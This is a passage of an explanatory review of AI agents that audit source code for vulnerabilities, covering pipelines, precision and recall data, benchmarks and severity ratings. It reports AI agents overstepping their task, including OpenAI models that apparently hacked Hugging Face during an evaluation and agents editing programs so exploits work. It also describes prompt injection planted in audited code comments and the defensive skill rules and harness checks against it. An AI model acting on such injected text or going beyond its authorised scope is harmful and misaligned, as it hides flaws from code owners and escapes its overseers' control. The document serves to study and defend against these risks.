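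### From 20,799 candidates to 7,245

Cloudflare's lifetime totals, as of June 2026, show how much the later stages remove:

| Step | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the discovery harness | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | about 12,057 |
| Pool after adding another harness's findings | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as misrouted or low-risk | 1,154 |
| Left for engineering teams | 7,245 |

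The first step removes about 8,700 candidates, or 42%. Besides false findings, these include duplicates, findings that still needed manual reproduction and bugs that Cloudflare deliberately sent elsewhere. The drop is large partly because Cloudflare sets its hunters to over-report, since several small weaknesses can sometimes combine into a serious attack.

The later stages of an audit mostly sort findings. Duplicates account for more than four-fifths of what the validation system removes, partly because agents search the same code repeatedly. In Cloudflare's example, a single pass over a repository of about 30,000 lines produces 100 findings, which reduce to 80 distinct bugs, about ten of them urgent. Over many runs, agents keep finding the same bugs, and Cloudflare puts the lifetime reduction at roughly 65%, compared with 20% for the single pass.

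That 65% is slightly off because the 20,799 candidates came only from Cloudflare's own discovery harness, while the 7,245 findings may include some from the other harness. The other harness added about 1,784 findings to the pool. Depending on how many of those remained at the end, between 26% and 35% of the original candidates reached an engineering team.

The 7,245 findings are items that the system flagged as worth acting on, including configuration errors and risky dependencies, not a count of proven vulnerabilities. Cloudflare does not report how many its engineers accepted as real, so readers cannot calculate the harness's precision. The findings came from 145 repositories, more than the 128 that the discovery harness covers, because the total includes findings from the other harness. Cloudflare says they came from a ring-fenced experiment and do not represent unpatched flaws in its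 live products.

Still, the saving in human effort is large. If an engineer needed half an hour to assess each item, the raw candidates would take about 10,400 hours, or nearly six working years for one person, while the final list would take about two.

### Where people come in

Cloudflare's engineers mostly join near the end, when there is a finding, a test and a draft patch to review. Two other systems involve people in quite different ways.

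*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a six-stage open-source system that ran on eight well-known projects without manual intervention. The first two stages use ordinary program analysis, with no language model, to split the code into functions and discard those that outside input can't reach. This cut 64,132 functions to 2,281. A language model then picked out 586 that looked exposed to attack, and a stronger model flagged 376 of those as possibly vulnerable.

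In the fifth stage, the model plays a realistic attacker who has a web browser but no administrator's password or access to the server. It must try several approaches before concluding that there is no flaw. The attack must also harm someone other than the attacker, so a library member who can scramble only her own reading list has not found a vulnerability. After this stage, 190 findings remained, about half of those flagged. Findings were often rejected because the program cleaned the input first, the attack required a login, or the browser's protections blocked it.

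The final stage builds a temporary test environment for each finding and tries to carry out the attack in it. This worked for 144 of the 190 findings. Some of the other 46 may well be real, since flaws that depend on precise timing or on several connected services are hard to recreate automatically. In 8 cases the test failed to run properly, and in 24 the result was inconclusive.

Korda and Evron treat the 144 as a lower bound on how many of the 190 were right, which assumes that a successful test always means a real flaw. Cloudflare's experience suggests that it doesn't. In OpenAnt, a model writes both the test and the environment it runs in, so a test could succeed because the environment is unrealistic. The paper doesn't report verdicts from the projects' maintainers, which would be a better check.

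The early filtering cut the cost of the whole evaluation to $1,461, from an estimated $23,700 if the models had examined every function. However, if the filter wrongly discards a vulnerable function, no later stage can recover it.

OpenAnt's reliance on program analysis is consistent with Cloudflare's experience of hunters ignoring Semgrep, because the two systems use analysis differently. Cloudflare gave its agents Semgrep as an optional tool that suggests possible flaws, which the hunters can look for themselves. OpenAnt runs its analysis before any agent starts, to select the code worth reading.

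*From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) describes a workflow from the French security company Quarkslab in which agents read the code and propose leads, while a researcher checks every important step and decides what deserves more time. The workflow maps the code, divides it into manageable pieces, analyses them, sorts the leads and writes proofs of concept. It then looks for flaws that can be combined and develops an exploit.

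Lair argues that when a tool makes every decision itself, the researcher gets only a conclusion and has to redo much of the work to check it. If each stage produces a result that someone can inspect, mistakes are easier to catch before other work depends on them. Lair regards researchers' attention as the scarce resource, so the workflow uses machine time for filtering before a person has to look.

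Quarkslab tried the workflow on FreeRDP, an open-source program for using one computer from another. It found two vulnerabilities that together let an attacker run code on the user's machine. The result is impressive, but it comes from one target, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

Constant supervision makes more sense for Quarkslab than it would for Cloudflare. A researcher studying one unfamiliar program needs to understand it anyway and can redirect the agents along the way, but nobody could follow the agents that closely across 128 repositories. Quarkslab also continued to a working exploit, while Cloudflare's published skill instructs the agent to stop at the smallest result that shows a boundary has failed. For the library flaw, that would be one made-up member seeing one made-up loan. This is usually enough for the owner to fix the flaw, and it gives an attacker less to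 use if the report leaks.

### Risks to the team running the agent

An audit agent has to read the code it checks, and that code may be a client's most valuable secret. If the model runs on another company's servers, parts of the code have to be sent there. Avoiding this is one of the main design constraints in *The Augmented Auditor* (Tellier and Vincent, 2026). Tellier and Vincent work for the security firm Synacktiv, which runs an open-weight model behind its own gateway so that clients' code never leaves the firm. This rules out the strongest closed models.

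Cloudflare took the other route when it turned its harness into a service for customers. *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*, by Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues, explains that the harness runs at Cloudflare but sends its prompts to OpenAI's servers. It can examine only code the customer has authorised. Before anything reaches the model, the service removes material the investigation doesn't need and redacts whatever the customer's agreement specifies. Redaction can hide passwords and personal details, but not the code under examination, because the model must read that code to find the flaw.

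The results need protection too. A database like Cloudflare's holds thousands of findings, many with a working test attached. Until the owners of the affected code install the fixes, anyone who stole the database would have a list of weaknesses with much of the checking already done.

A second danger is prompt injection from the audited code, for instance through a comment addressed to an AI reviewer. A community skill listed on OpenSkillIndex warns that such text could make an agent omit findings or report a clean result. It instructs the agent to treat everything in the audited files as data and to report any attempted manipulation as a critical finding.

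That instruction helps only as long as the model follows it. Having a second agent validate the findings doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it reads the same files and may meet the same hidden text. Sanderson and colleagues describe a harness with firmer protection. It also treats source code, logs and traffic records as evidence, but it logs every tool call and checks it against the investigation's access rules before the call runs. Because these checks run outside the model, a misleading comment can't override them. They limit what a deceived agent can do, but they won't reveal a flaw that it has been persuaded to ignore.

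Hostile code can cause more direct harm when an agent runs it. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that two security teams found a weakness in ARTEX, an AI tool that probes running systems for flaws. They showed that a system under attack could run its own code inside the isolated environment where ARTEX keeps its credentials. Honest testers face the same problem, and so does a source-code audit whenever an agent builds the program or runs its tests. An unsafe third-party skill also gives attackers a way in.

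The agent may also go beyond its task without any hostile text to prompt it. It may edit the program to make an exploit work, which usually harms only the audit. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports a more serious case, in which OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during an evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the hack in July 2026.

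Cloudflare's published skill therefore restricts what an agent may do as well as what it may report. Installing the skill does not authorise a full audit, which the user must request. The agent may read the source but not change it, and it must use invented accounts and stay away from live systems. An agent that has strayed from its task may not follow these written instructions, so the skill also requires the operating system to enforce a sandbox around any code from the audited program. If that isn't possible, the agent must not run the code and must report the suspected flaw as needing validation, so a team without a proper sandbox will confirm fewer findings.

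## What do these assistants find reliably?

Cloudflare's harness sent 7,245 findings to engineering teams, but the company has not published how many were real. Other developers have published this share, called precision, and the best set-ups now reach about nine in ten. Their tests differ so much that a common scale helps in describing them.

### A scale for claims about agents

For their November 2026 review, Lbath and colleagues devised a scale to rate discovery, validation, patching and patch validation separately. They modeled it on the levels of driving automation, which describe a car by what the driver still has to do.

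| Level | What the system does | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | The whole task |
| A1 | Gives advice | Every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps | Deciding on the steps |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task | Preparing each target and helping when the system gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target | Choosing the target |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets, works on many over long periods and recovers from its own failures | Nothing |

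A chatbot that suggests where the library program might lack a permission check is at A1. An agent that is given the code and works alone until it files a report is at A4. People may still check an A4 agent's report afterwards, which is how Lbath and colleagues measure correctness.

The scale divides correctness into four categories by precision, the share of reported findings that are right. At C0 most findings are wrong, and the autonomy level doesn't count. At C1 most are right, but each still needs checking. At C2 they are right as often as an expert's, which Lbath and colleagues take to be about 90% where nobody has published an expert rate. C3 requires the same precision as C2, but in code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. The scale uses precision because people can check every reported finding, whereas nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains.

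Evidence grades show how far to trust a result. E1 means the developer reported the result, E2 means the report also includes details outsiders can check, such as named targets or advisories, and E3 means an independent party has confirmed the result. Tests on planted flaws can support a rating, but Lbath and colleagues keep them separate from results on real software.

For discovery and validation, they conclude that agents have reached A4 with expert precision at every level of access, from labs' internal systems to open-weight models. Only Claude Mythos Preview has reached C3. The A5 rating comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and others, in which OpenAI's models chose targets that nobody had given them.

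Language-model agents did most of the scoring for the review, drawing on more than 50,000 sources. Two of the human authors first rated 16 categories themselves and chose the same autonomy level as the agents in only 10. They then wrote their preferences as rules and had the agents rescore everything, after which the two sides agreed on 15 of the 16. The second result is not an independent check, because by then the agents were following the authors' rules and the authors were reviewing the agents' proposals.

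### How often the findings are real

Four results in the review show how precision has developed:

| System | Findings confirmed | Number checked | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, June 2025 | 72% | 886 closed reports | The bug-bounty programmes that received them |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 90.6% | 1,752 | Six security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic |
| Aikido Attack, May 2026 | 96% | Not given in the review | The security firm Doyensec |
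| A published harness with DeepSeek V4 Pro, October 2026 | 94.5% | About 53 per run, over two runs | The researchers' own review process |

XBOW's result is mainly of historical interest. The company's agent looked for flaws in other organisations' systems and submitted them through HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. XBOW's staff vetted the reports before submission, so 72% is the combined precision of the agent and its human reviewers, and the agent's precision alone was probably lower.

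The Mythos Preview figure is based on the largest sample. According to Anthropic's May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, the model reported 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic projects from this that the scan will yield nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities, which assumes that reviewers would confirm the remaining findings at the same rate. The 90.6% doesn't cover the nearly 17,000 findings that the model rated as less severe.

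Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questions Anthropic's precision rate of above 90%. Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data vendor VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger of disclosures about five months into the project. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, which seems odd for a system with that precision.

However, the ledger contained 2,736 findings, most of which had reached maintainers but had no confirmed fix. Only 9% of the total had been withdrawn, about what we would expect from Anthropic's rate. Some may have been withdrawn for reasons other than being false, such as a fix that already existed. More worryingly, reviewers may have already approved the withdrawn findings. Each false one would then be an error that the review missed, and more could turn up as maintainers work through the rest.

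Maintainers can also be stricter than reviewers about what counts as a vulnerability. Garrity cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who received five findings from Mythos Preview. One was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives. Five findings are far too few to estimate a rate, but they came from the kind of heavily examined code for which the model has its C3 rating.

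The DeepSeek result comes from *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), which tested 24 combinations of model and agent software on one real program. The program, referred to as Conduit, passes requests to language models. Its vulnerabilities were not public at the time, so the models could not have memorised published descriptions of them, although they may have seen the source code in training.

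DeepSeek's false-report rate of 5.5% was the lowest of the 24 results, and the highest was 34.5%. An earlier release of the same DeepSeek model had a rate of 26.3%. The lowest of 24 rates is probably low partly by chance, so a team that copies this set-up would probably get somewhat more false reports. However, Galea Curmi and Wilde counted any finding that their review could not settle as a false report, so the rate may include some real findings.

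### Why the rates don't form a ranking

The systems in the table searched different code, and checkers judged their findings by different standards, so the table does not show that Aikido Attack is better than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview searched established open-source projects, some of which people had been checking for decades, while the DeepSeek harness searched about 150 files of one program. A bug-bounty programme decides whether a report matters to its own company, whereas a hired security firm decides whether a flaw exists.

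Each figure also covers only a selected set of findings. Anthropic's sample included only findings that the model rated as serious, XBOW's included only closed reports that staff had approved, and the DeepSeek figure covers only findings that remained after the model rechecked its work.

Even in a single test, the most precise system may not be the most useful, because an agent can raise its precision by reporting only its highest-confidence findings. On Conduit, DeepSeek found an average of 50 vulnerabilities per run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found 105.5, and 10.6% of its reports were false. Most teams would accept checking about 65 more reports to find about 55 more real vulnerabilities.

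The models' checks on their own findings involve the same compromise. Across all 24 combinations, the models kept 3,979 real vulnerabilities and threw out 455 others that were judged real in a later review. These totals count a flaw once for each model that found it, but they suggest that self-checking removed about a tenth of the real findings.

### Finding the same flaw twice

Even a precise tool can find different flaws each time it runs. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran every combination twice and found that an average run caught between 68% and 91% of what the same model found across both runs. The share of all existing flaws that a run catches is lower, because even two runs together miss some.

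Different models also found different flaws. The 24 combinations together found 265 vulnerabilities in Conduit, and the best of them, GLM-5.3, found 160 over two runs. Thirty-eight vulnerabilities were each found by only one model. A clean report from a single run is therefore weak evidence that code is safe, even when the flaws a model reports are nearly always real.

The instructions make a large difference too. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a minimal request to look for vulnerabilities with detailed instructions that included a table of flaw categories and guidance on avoiding false positives. This is close to testing a security skill by running the assistant with and without it, which has still not been done for published skills on ordinary software. They also tried adding a map of how the program's functions call one another, generated with the analysis tool CodeQL. The table gives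 the average number of vulnerabilities per run, with the false-report rate in brackets.

| Model | Minimal request | Detailed instructions | Detailed instructions and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 (10.0%) | 86.5 (6.5%) | 80 (5.3%) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 (18.4%) | 91.5 (11.2%) | 87 (18.3%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 (13.3%) | 71.5 (28.4%) | 42 (29.4%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 (32.3%) | 21 (20.8%) | 25.5 (32.9%) |

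All four models found more with detailed instructions, and three of them also became more precise. GLM-5.1 more than doubled its total, but its false-report rate also doubled. The cost of a GLM-5.1 run rose from about $13 to $71, so part of the gain may have come from doing more work rather than from better guidance.

Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise that the code map helps weaker models most. They base this on comparing the minimal request with a set-up that had both the map and detailed instructions. When they added the map to already detailed instructions, only Gemma, the smallest model, found more. They ran each set-up only twice, and results from the minimal request sometimes shifted by a third between runs, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance.

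### Big Sleep and a specialist fuzzer

Precision is a poor measure of what agents add to older tools. The best evidence on that comes from Google Project Zero's comparison on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In its earlier success with SQLite, the team had compared Big Sleep with a general-purpose fuzzer. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) instead compares the agent with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built specifically for JavaScript engines.

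Both tools search new V8 code as part of Google's normal work. Fuzzilli runs continuously and usually picks up a change within hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reads the latest changes and writes a test for any bug it suspects. Groß counted their reports from April to September 2026 in three ways:

| What counts | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
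| Vulnerabilities that received a fix, excluding duplicates and intended behaviour | 45 | 37 |

The lead changes twice between Big Sleep and Fuzzilli, depending on which bug reports are counted. Many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned configuration problems, which were genuine but had little effect on security. Fuzzilli's total included many duplicate crashes. Groß considers the final count roughly a tie. He doesn't compare the cost per bug because Google has put some effort into making the fuzzing system cheaper to run, but not Big Sleep.

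Only 25% of the specific bugs reported in those six months overlapped. Groß thinks this way of counting tends to underestimate the overlap, which was estimated at about 60% in separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. The 25% figure comes from the bug tracker, which records what each tool actually reported, while the experiments tested what each tool could find.

Much of the gap probably depends on which tool finds a bug first. If Fuzzilli finds a bug on Monday morning and a developer fixes it that afternoon, Big Sleep may never be run on the faulty code. The tracker then credits the bug to Fuzzilli alone, although Big Sleep might have found it on Tuesday. An experiment can remove that advantage by running both tools on the old code. But it may then favor Big Sleep, because the language model could have been trained on text about a bug from 2023.

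On either estimate, a large share of the vulnerabilities could be found with one tool but not the other. Groß recommends using both. The comparison covers one program with an unusually good fuzzer, so agents may add more in software without a specialist fuzzer, or in web applications where the important flaws don't cause crashes.

### Where agents did well in Patch the Planet

An agent can also run the older tools itself. Trail of Bits saw this in the first week of Patch the Planet, a programme with OpenAI in which the firm's engineers use OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects and highlights three methods.

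The first was fuzzing. Engineers asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to find remotely exploitable flaws in a heavily reviewed C library, without telling it how. The model ruled out reading the source as inefficient and built a fuzzing laboratory instead. It took starting inputs from the library's existing tests, connected fuzzers to about a dozen entry points, and simulated an operating system under strain to reach library states that earlier tests had not. This took less than a day, and Trail of Bits estimates that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks.

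Variant analysis that started from past CVE records also worked well. Trail of Bits says the analysis found new issues with almost no noise, but gives no count of false positives.

The third method was differential testing, which involves giving the same input to several programs that should behave identically and investigating any disagreement. If one program accepts an input that another rejects, at least one of them may have misread the standard they both claim to support. The agents compared cryptographic libraries this way and found several problems in how the libraries handle X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity.

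Trail of Bits sells security work, ran the programme with the company that makes the model, and chose which successes to highlight. Those successes are good evidence of what agents can do when experts direct them and check the results, but they can't show how often the same methods fail.

### Does reliability depend on a mechanical check?

These successes suggest that agents are reliable where a machine can check the answer. Crashes found by a fuzzer and disagreements between two cryptographic libraries are both easy to reproduce. An agent can use these checks to discard its wrong guesses before anyone has to read them.

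A crash or a passing test doesn't guarantee a useful report. Many of the V8 reports were based on crashes, but only 37 of Fuzzilli's 178 vulnerability reports and 45 of Big Sleep's 95 met Groß's final standard. A crash proves that something went wrong, but not that the bug is new or that developers need to act. Similarly, Cloudflare's agents wrote tests that passed but demonstrated permitted behaviour.

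A finding also doesn't have to involve a crash. In aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers, Patch the Planet found cookies that could become valid for more sites than intended after being saved and reloaded, and login credentials that could go to the wrong site. The maintainers fixed all eight issues in that batch within hours.

Conduit provides broader evidence. Its largest groups of vulnerabilities were ways to bypass the program's own policies (68 of 265) and ways to make a server send requests on an attacker's behalf or to mislead it about web addresses (55). Five of the 24 combinations of model and agent software still had false-report rates below 10%. All 24 worked on the same code and faced the same review, so the availability of a mechanical check can't explain the spread from 5.5% to 34.5%, which must come mostly from the models and the agent software.

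A better explanation is that agents need a clear standard of correct behaviour. For memory errors, the standard is the same for every program, and a tool can detect violations. In differential testing, the standard comes from the other program, and in variant analysis it comes from the known flaw and its fix. For most other flaws, someone has to write the standard down. Trail of Bits found that the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects, was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives. Its general-purpose skill for judging findings, fp-check, gave only limited help.

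The library program's loans page fits this pattern. An agent might guess that members should see only their own loans, but that guess could be wrong, because some libraries might let parents see their children's. Once the maintainers write the rule down, the test with two made-up members becomes mechanical.

### The kinds of flaw that AI finds

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) used public records to compare vulnerabilities that AI had probably found with the rest. In that comparison, half of the AI-found flaws could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

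Google also rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of other flaws. Mascellino (2026) notes in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that these are the company's own ratings, not standard severity scores. The remaining flaws, about 3% of each group, must be rated higher than medium. By these ratings, a smaller share of AI-found flaws are minor, but the most dangerous flaws are no more common among them.

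Google's researchers attribute much of the difference to the targets people choose for the agents. Security teams use them on important infrastructure and on code that guards sensitive privileges, where a flaw is more likely to be serious whether a person or an agent finds it.

Lbath and colleagues provide some support for this. They compared CVE records that credit an AI system with other records from the same issuing organisations and found that about the same share of each group was rated critical or high. Their measure of severity differs from Google's, so the two results don't conflict directly. But if AI found inherently worse flaws, the AI-credited records would probably have higher ratings than the others, even within the same organisations.

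Both studies depend on incomplete records. CVE records have no standard label for AI discovery, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a record. People who find a flaw with an agent may not mention the agent. The flaws identified as AI-found therefore come disproportionately from organisations that publicise their tools.

Agents may also find flaws that people had overlooked for a long time, though the evidence is indirect. In software where Lbath and colleagues could date the faulty code, severe bugs at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of that increase was part of a general rise in reported vulnerabilities, and few of the records name the tool that found the bug.

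### Was Mythos Preview a leap in finding flaws?

The security writer Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos Preview is much better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, which many people assumed because Anthropic restricted it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the belief "just not true" and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details outsiders would need to judge its claims. His short post doesn't include a comparison of its own.

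Mozilla's experience is the best argument on the other side. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. However, Mozilla may also have searched longer and used a better harness for Firefox 150, which could raise the count regardless of the model.

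The Conduit test gives reason to doubt that finding flaws requires the most expensive model, although it did not include Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Luna found more vulnerabilities per run than Claude Opus 5 (105.5 against 76.5), at $0.11 per confirmed vulnerability compared with $1.34. But Conduit is a single, fairly small target, so the test might not show a more expensive model's advantage in difficult, heavily audited code.

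### What benchmarks can measure

A benchmark has a fixed number of known flaws, so researchers can use it to measure recall, the share of those flaws that an assistant finds. Measuring recall is usually impossible in real software. CyberGym, one of the main benchmarks, uses real vulnerabilities that open-source projects have already patched. In the hardest version of its discovery task, the agent gets no description of the flaw.

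Galea Curmi and Wilde tried this version on 21 files from C and C++ projects. With the basic harness, Composer-2.5 found the known flaw in 17 files, GPT-5.5 in 14, GLM-5.1 in 8 and Gemma-4-31B in 4. Each model found the flaw in one or two more files with the code map. The four models ranked in the same order as on Conduit with detailed instructions, which is mildly encouraging given how different the software was.

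The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers told each model which file contained the flaw. CyberGym's vulnerabilities are also public, so a model may have read the advisory or the fix during training. And because scoring is based on one known flaw, it ignores any other flaws a model finds and any false reports it files alongside the right answer. On Conduit, Composer-2.5 found slightly more vulnerabilities than GPT-5.5, but its false-report rate was nearly twice as high, a difference that CyberGym scores don't measure.

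Some newer benchmarks address parts of this. ZeroDayBench uses 22 new critical vulnerabilities so that models can't rely on memory, and CVE-Bench repeats each task five times because a single attempt depends partly on luck. Others, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, test how well a model can write an exploit. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview leads on both, but a high score there doesn't show that the model would have found the flaw.

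## What do they miss or misjudge?

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, so it doesn't account for flaws an assistant misses. An assistant whose findings are nearly all real may still have missed most of the flaws in the code. Assistants also often overstate the severity of the flaws they find, and sometimes dismiss a real flaw as a false alarm.

### Why nobody knows the recall

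Nobody knows the total number of flaws in a real program, so researchers can't calculate recall, the share of those flaws that a search finds.

Suppose the library program contains 200 flaws and two systems audit it. System A reports 20 findings, 18 of them real, and system B reports 200, 180 of them real. Both have a precision of 90%, but A's recall is 9% and B's is 90%. A team that used only system A would see that most of its reports were correct, but would have no sign that it had missed 182 flaws.

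Cloudflare gives no figure for the flaws its harness misses and calls any claimed recall "entirely speculative". Recall can be measured on flaws planted as a test. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge together found 86% of the planted flaws, but that figure applies only to the kinds of flaw that people thought to plant.

A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that software is safe. System A might well report nothing on a smaller program with a dozen flaws, and that report would look the same as one for a program with no flaws. A fault in the audit can also produce an empty report. Cloudflare's harness, for example, once recorded error messages as finished searches.

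Even a good audit covers only the code as it was when the audit ran. A full scan of a complex repository can take hours, and Cloudflare's longest took just over 14, so the company runs these scans periodically instead of on every change. If a developer removed a permission check the morning after a scan, the flaw might stay in the code until the next one.

### What repeated runs can reveal

Repeating an audit gives some idea of what the first run missed. Several runs of Cloudflare's original skill found about twice as many bugs in total as a single run, so a single run found at most about half of the bugs present.

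Two audits that find nearly the same flaws may still miss many others, because both may find mainly the simpler bugs, as Cloudflare's single runs tended to do. Taking the overlap as a sign that few flaws remain follows the same reasoning biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If nearly all are marked, the lake probably has few others, but this assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch.

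Suppose a hypothetical program has 60 easy flaws and 40 hard ones. Each run has an 80% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, a run finds 48 easy flaws and 2 hard ones, so its recall is 50%. Two runs together find about 61 flaws, with about 38 found by both. Judging from these results, each run seems to catch about 80% of the flaws. Capture-recapture, which is used to estimate fish populations from the overlap between two catches, puts the total at about 65 flaws instead of 100.

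More runs find more flaws, but slowly. After ten runs, the team would have found about 76 flaws, and the tenth run would have added only one or two. The search would look nearly finished even though about 24 flaws remained in the program. Even a run that finds nothing new doesn't prove that the search is complete.

Repeating a run won't help if the model has no chance of finding a particular flaw. A different model might find it, since models differed in what they found both at Cloudflare and in the Conduit test. Comparing models can therefore reveal flaws that one model misses, but not flaws that all of them miss.

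Cloudflare also tracks coverage, using its grid of code areas and classes of attack. When its engineers change an instruction, they run the harness on a repository set aside for testing and check whether it covers more of the grid. This is useful for comparing versions of the harness but less useful for measuring safety, because a cell is filled once an agent has looked there, even if the agent missed a flaw.

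Even tests that run every line of a program and take every branch can miss a flaw. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described one such flaw, which Claude Opus 4.6 found in CGIF, a library for GIF images. The library assumed that compressing data always makes it smaller, which is almost always true. But a rare sequence of operations makes the compressed data larger than the original, and it then overflows the space set aside for it.

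The people who release a program can also affect what an agent finds in it. A November 2026 paper by Tian and colleagues studies how to make code harder for such agents to audit.

### Flaws that break unwritten rules

The missing check on the library's loans page is a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines these as cases where software conflicts with the implicit rules for how it should work. Logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best, so a team may not need a complex setup to start looking.

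Some of the best-known counts of AI-found flaws largely leave out logic bugs. In their February work, Carlini and colleagues reported more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, but they concentrated on memory corruption because it is relatively easy to validate. Counts like this partly reflect what researchers chose to look for, so a low number of logic bugs doesn't mean the software has few of them.

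Other flaws depend on how the program is installed. Suppose the library program has a staff page with no login because its developers expected libraries to keep the page on an internal network. A library that does so may be safe, but one that puts the page on the internet exposes every member's address. The source code is the same in both cases, so an agent that sees only the code can report a serious flaw to the safe library or, if it trusts a code comment about the internal network, tell the exposed library that nothing is wrong.

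Cloudflare's harness can look up deployment records for the company's own services. An outside researcher auditing an open-source program has no such records, and thousands of organisations may each have installed it differently.

### Everything is critical

The same missing information affects severity ratings. In the first week of Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless given explicit guidance. If every report is marked critical, the ratings don't help the maintainer decide which to read first.

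The problem appears milder in Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview. Reviewers confirmed that 1,587 findings the model had rated high or critical were real flaws, but they agreed with that rating for only 1,094, so the model had overrated about 31% of them. The sample included only findings rated high or critical, so it doesn't measure how often the model underrates flaws.

Trail of Bits got the largest improvements from documents about the specific project, such as a threat model and severity criteria. A threat model for the library program might state that librarians may see every loan, so their access to loans is not a vulnerability. Severity criteria might rate reading a stranger's loans as high and reordering their wish list as low. An agent can't reliably work out these judgements from the code, because they depend on what the library cares about.

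The agent also has to read the documents. Trail of Bits had its most consistent results with files such as AGENTS.md, which give coding agents instructions about a project and can name the exact documents to consult. The firm recommends that maintainers write these files so that outside researchers can discard bad reports before sending them. It gives no counts of false positives with and without the documents, so the size of the effect is unclear.

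Documentation can also introduce errors. If the threat model lists a page as reachable only by staff, an agent may dismiss every flaw on that page, which is right only while the restriction holds.

Many organisations set deadlines for fixing flaws by severity score, such as 30 days for every high-severity flaw. Under such a rule, inflated scores create a lot of urgent work. Cloudflare instead prioritises flaws by whether an attacker could exploit them in production. In its worked example, fixes for the urgent bugs reach production within five days, and the rest follow over 15 to 20 days.

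### When an agent dismisses a real flaw

Many teams have thousands of warnings from static-analysis tools, most of them false, and would like an agent to sort them. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program puts a user's input and a fixed, harmless value into the same table, then uses only the harmless value in a system command. The scanners don't track which value was taken out, so they warn that the user could control the command. A person reading the code can see that the warning is wrong, and so can a good model.

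Xiong and Zhang tested three agent programs with three models from 2025. They began with the OWASP Benchmark, a set of small Java programs, 1,325 of which are safe. Together, four scanners flagged 1,303 of the safe programs (98.3%). Claude Sonnet 4 running in SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, cut this to 6.3%. The remaining errors in the study clustered in categories such as weak cryptography, where the right answer depends partly on policy. The 6.3% covers only the safe programs, so an agent could score 0% by dismissing every warning, including the correct ones.

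A test on 50 warnings from real Java projects shows the drawback more clearly. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages. The totals vary slightly, probably because some runs gave no usable verdict.

| Model and agent software | False alarms correctly dismissed | Real flaws wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Aider | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
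| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | 18 of 28 | 5 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

GPT-5 with OpenHands removed the largest share of false alarms, but it also discarded two-thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek with OpenHands kept every real flaw but left most of the false alarms for people to review.

GPT-5's result may be less bad than it looks. Only two of the 50 warnings matched a vulnerability the projects were known to have patched. One researcher labelled the other 48 by hand and counted a warning as real if it described the code accurately. Some of the warnings counted as real may therefore describe harmless code, and a sensible reviewer might also dismiss them.

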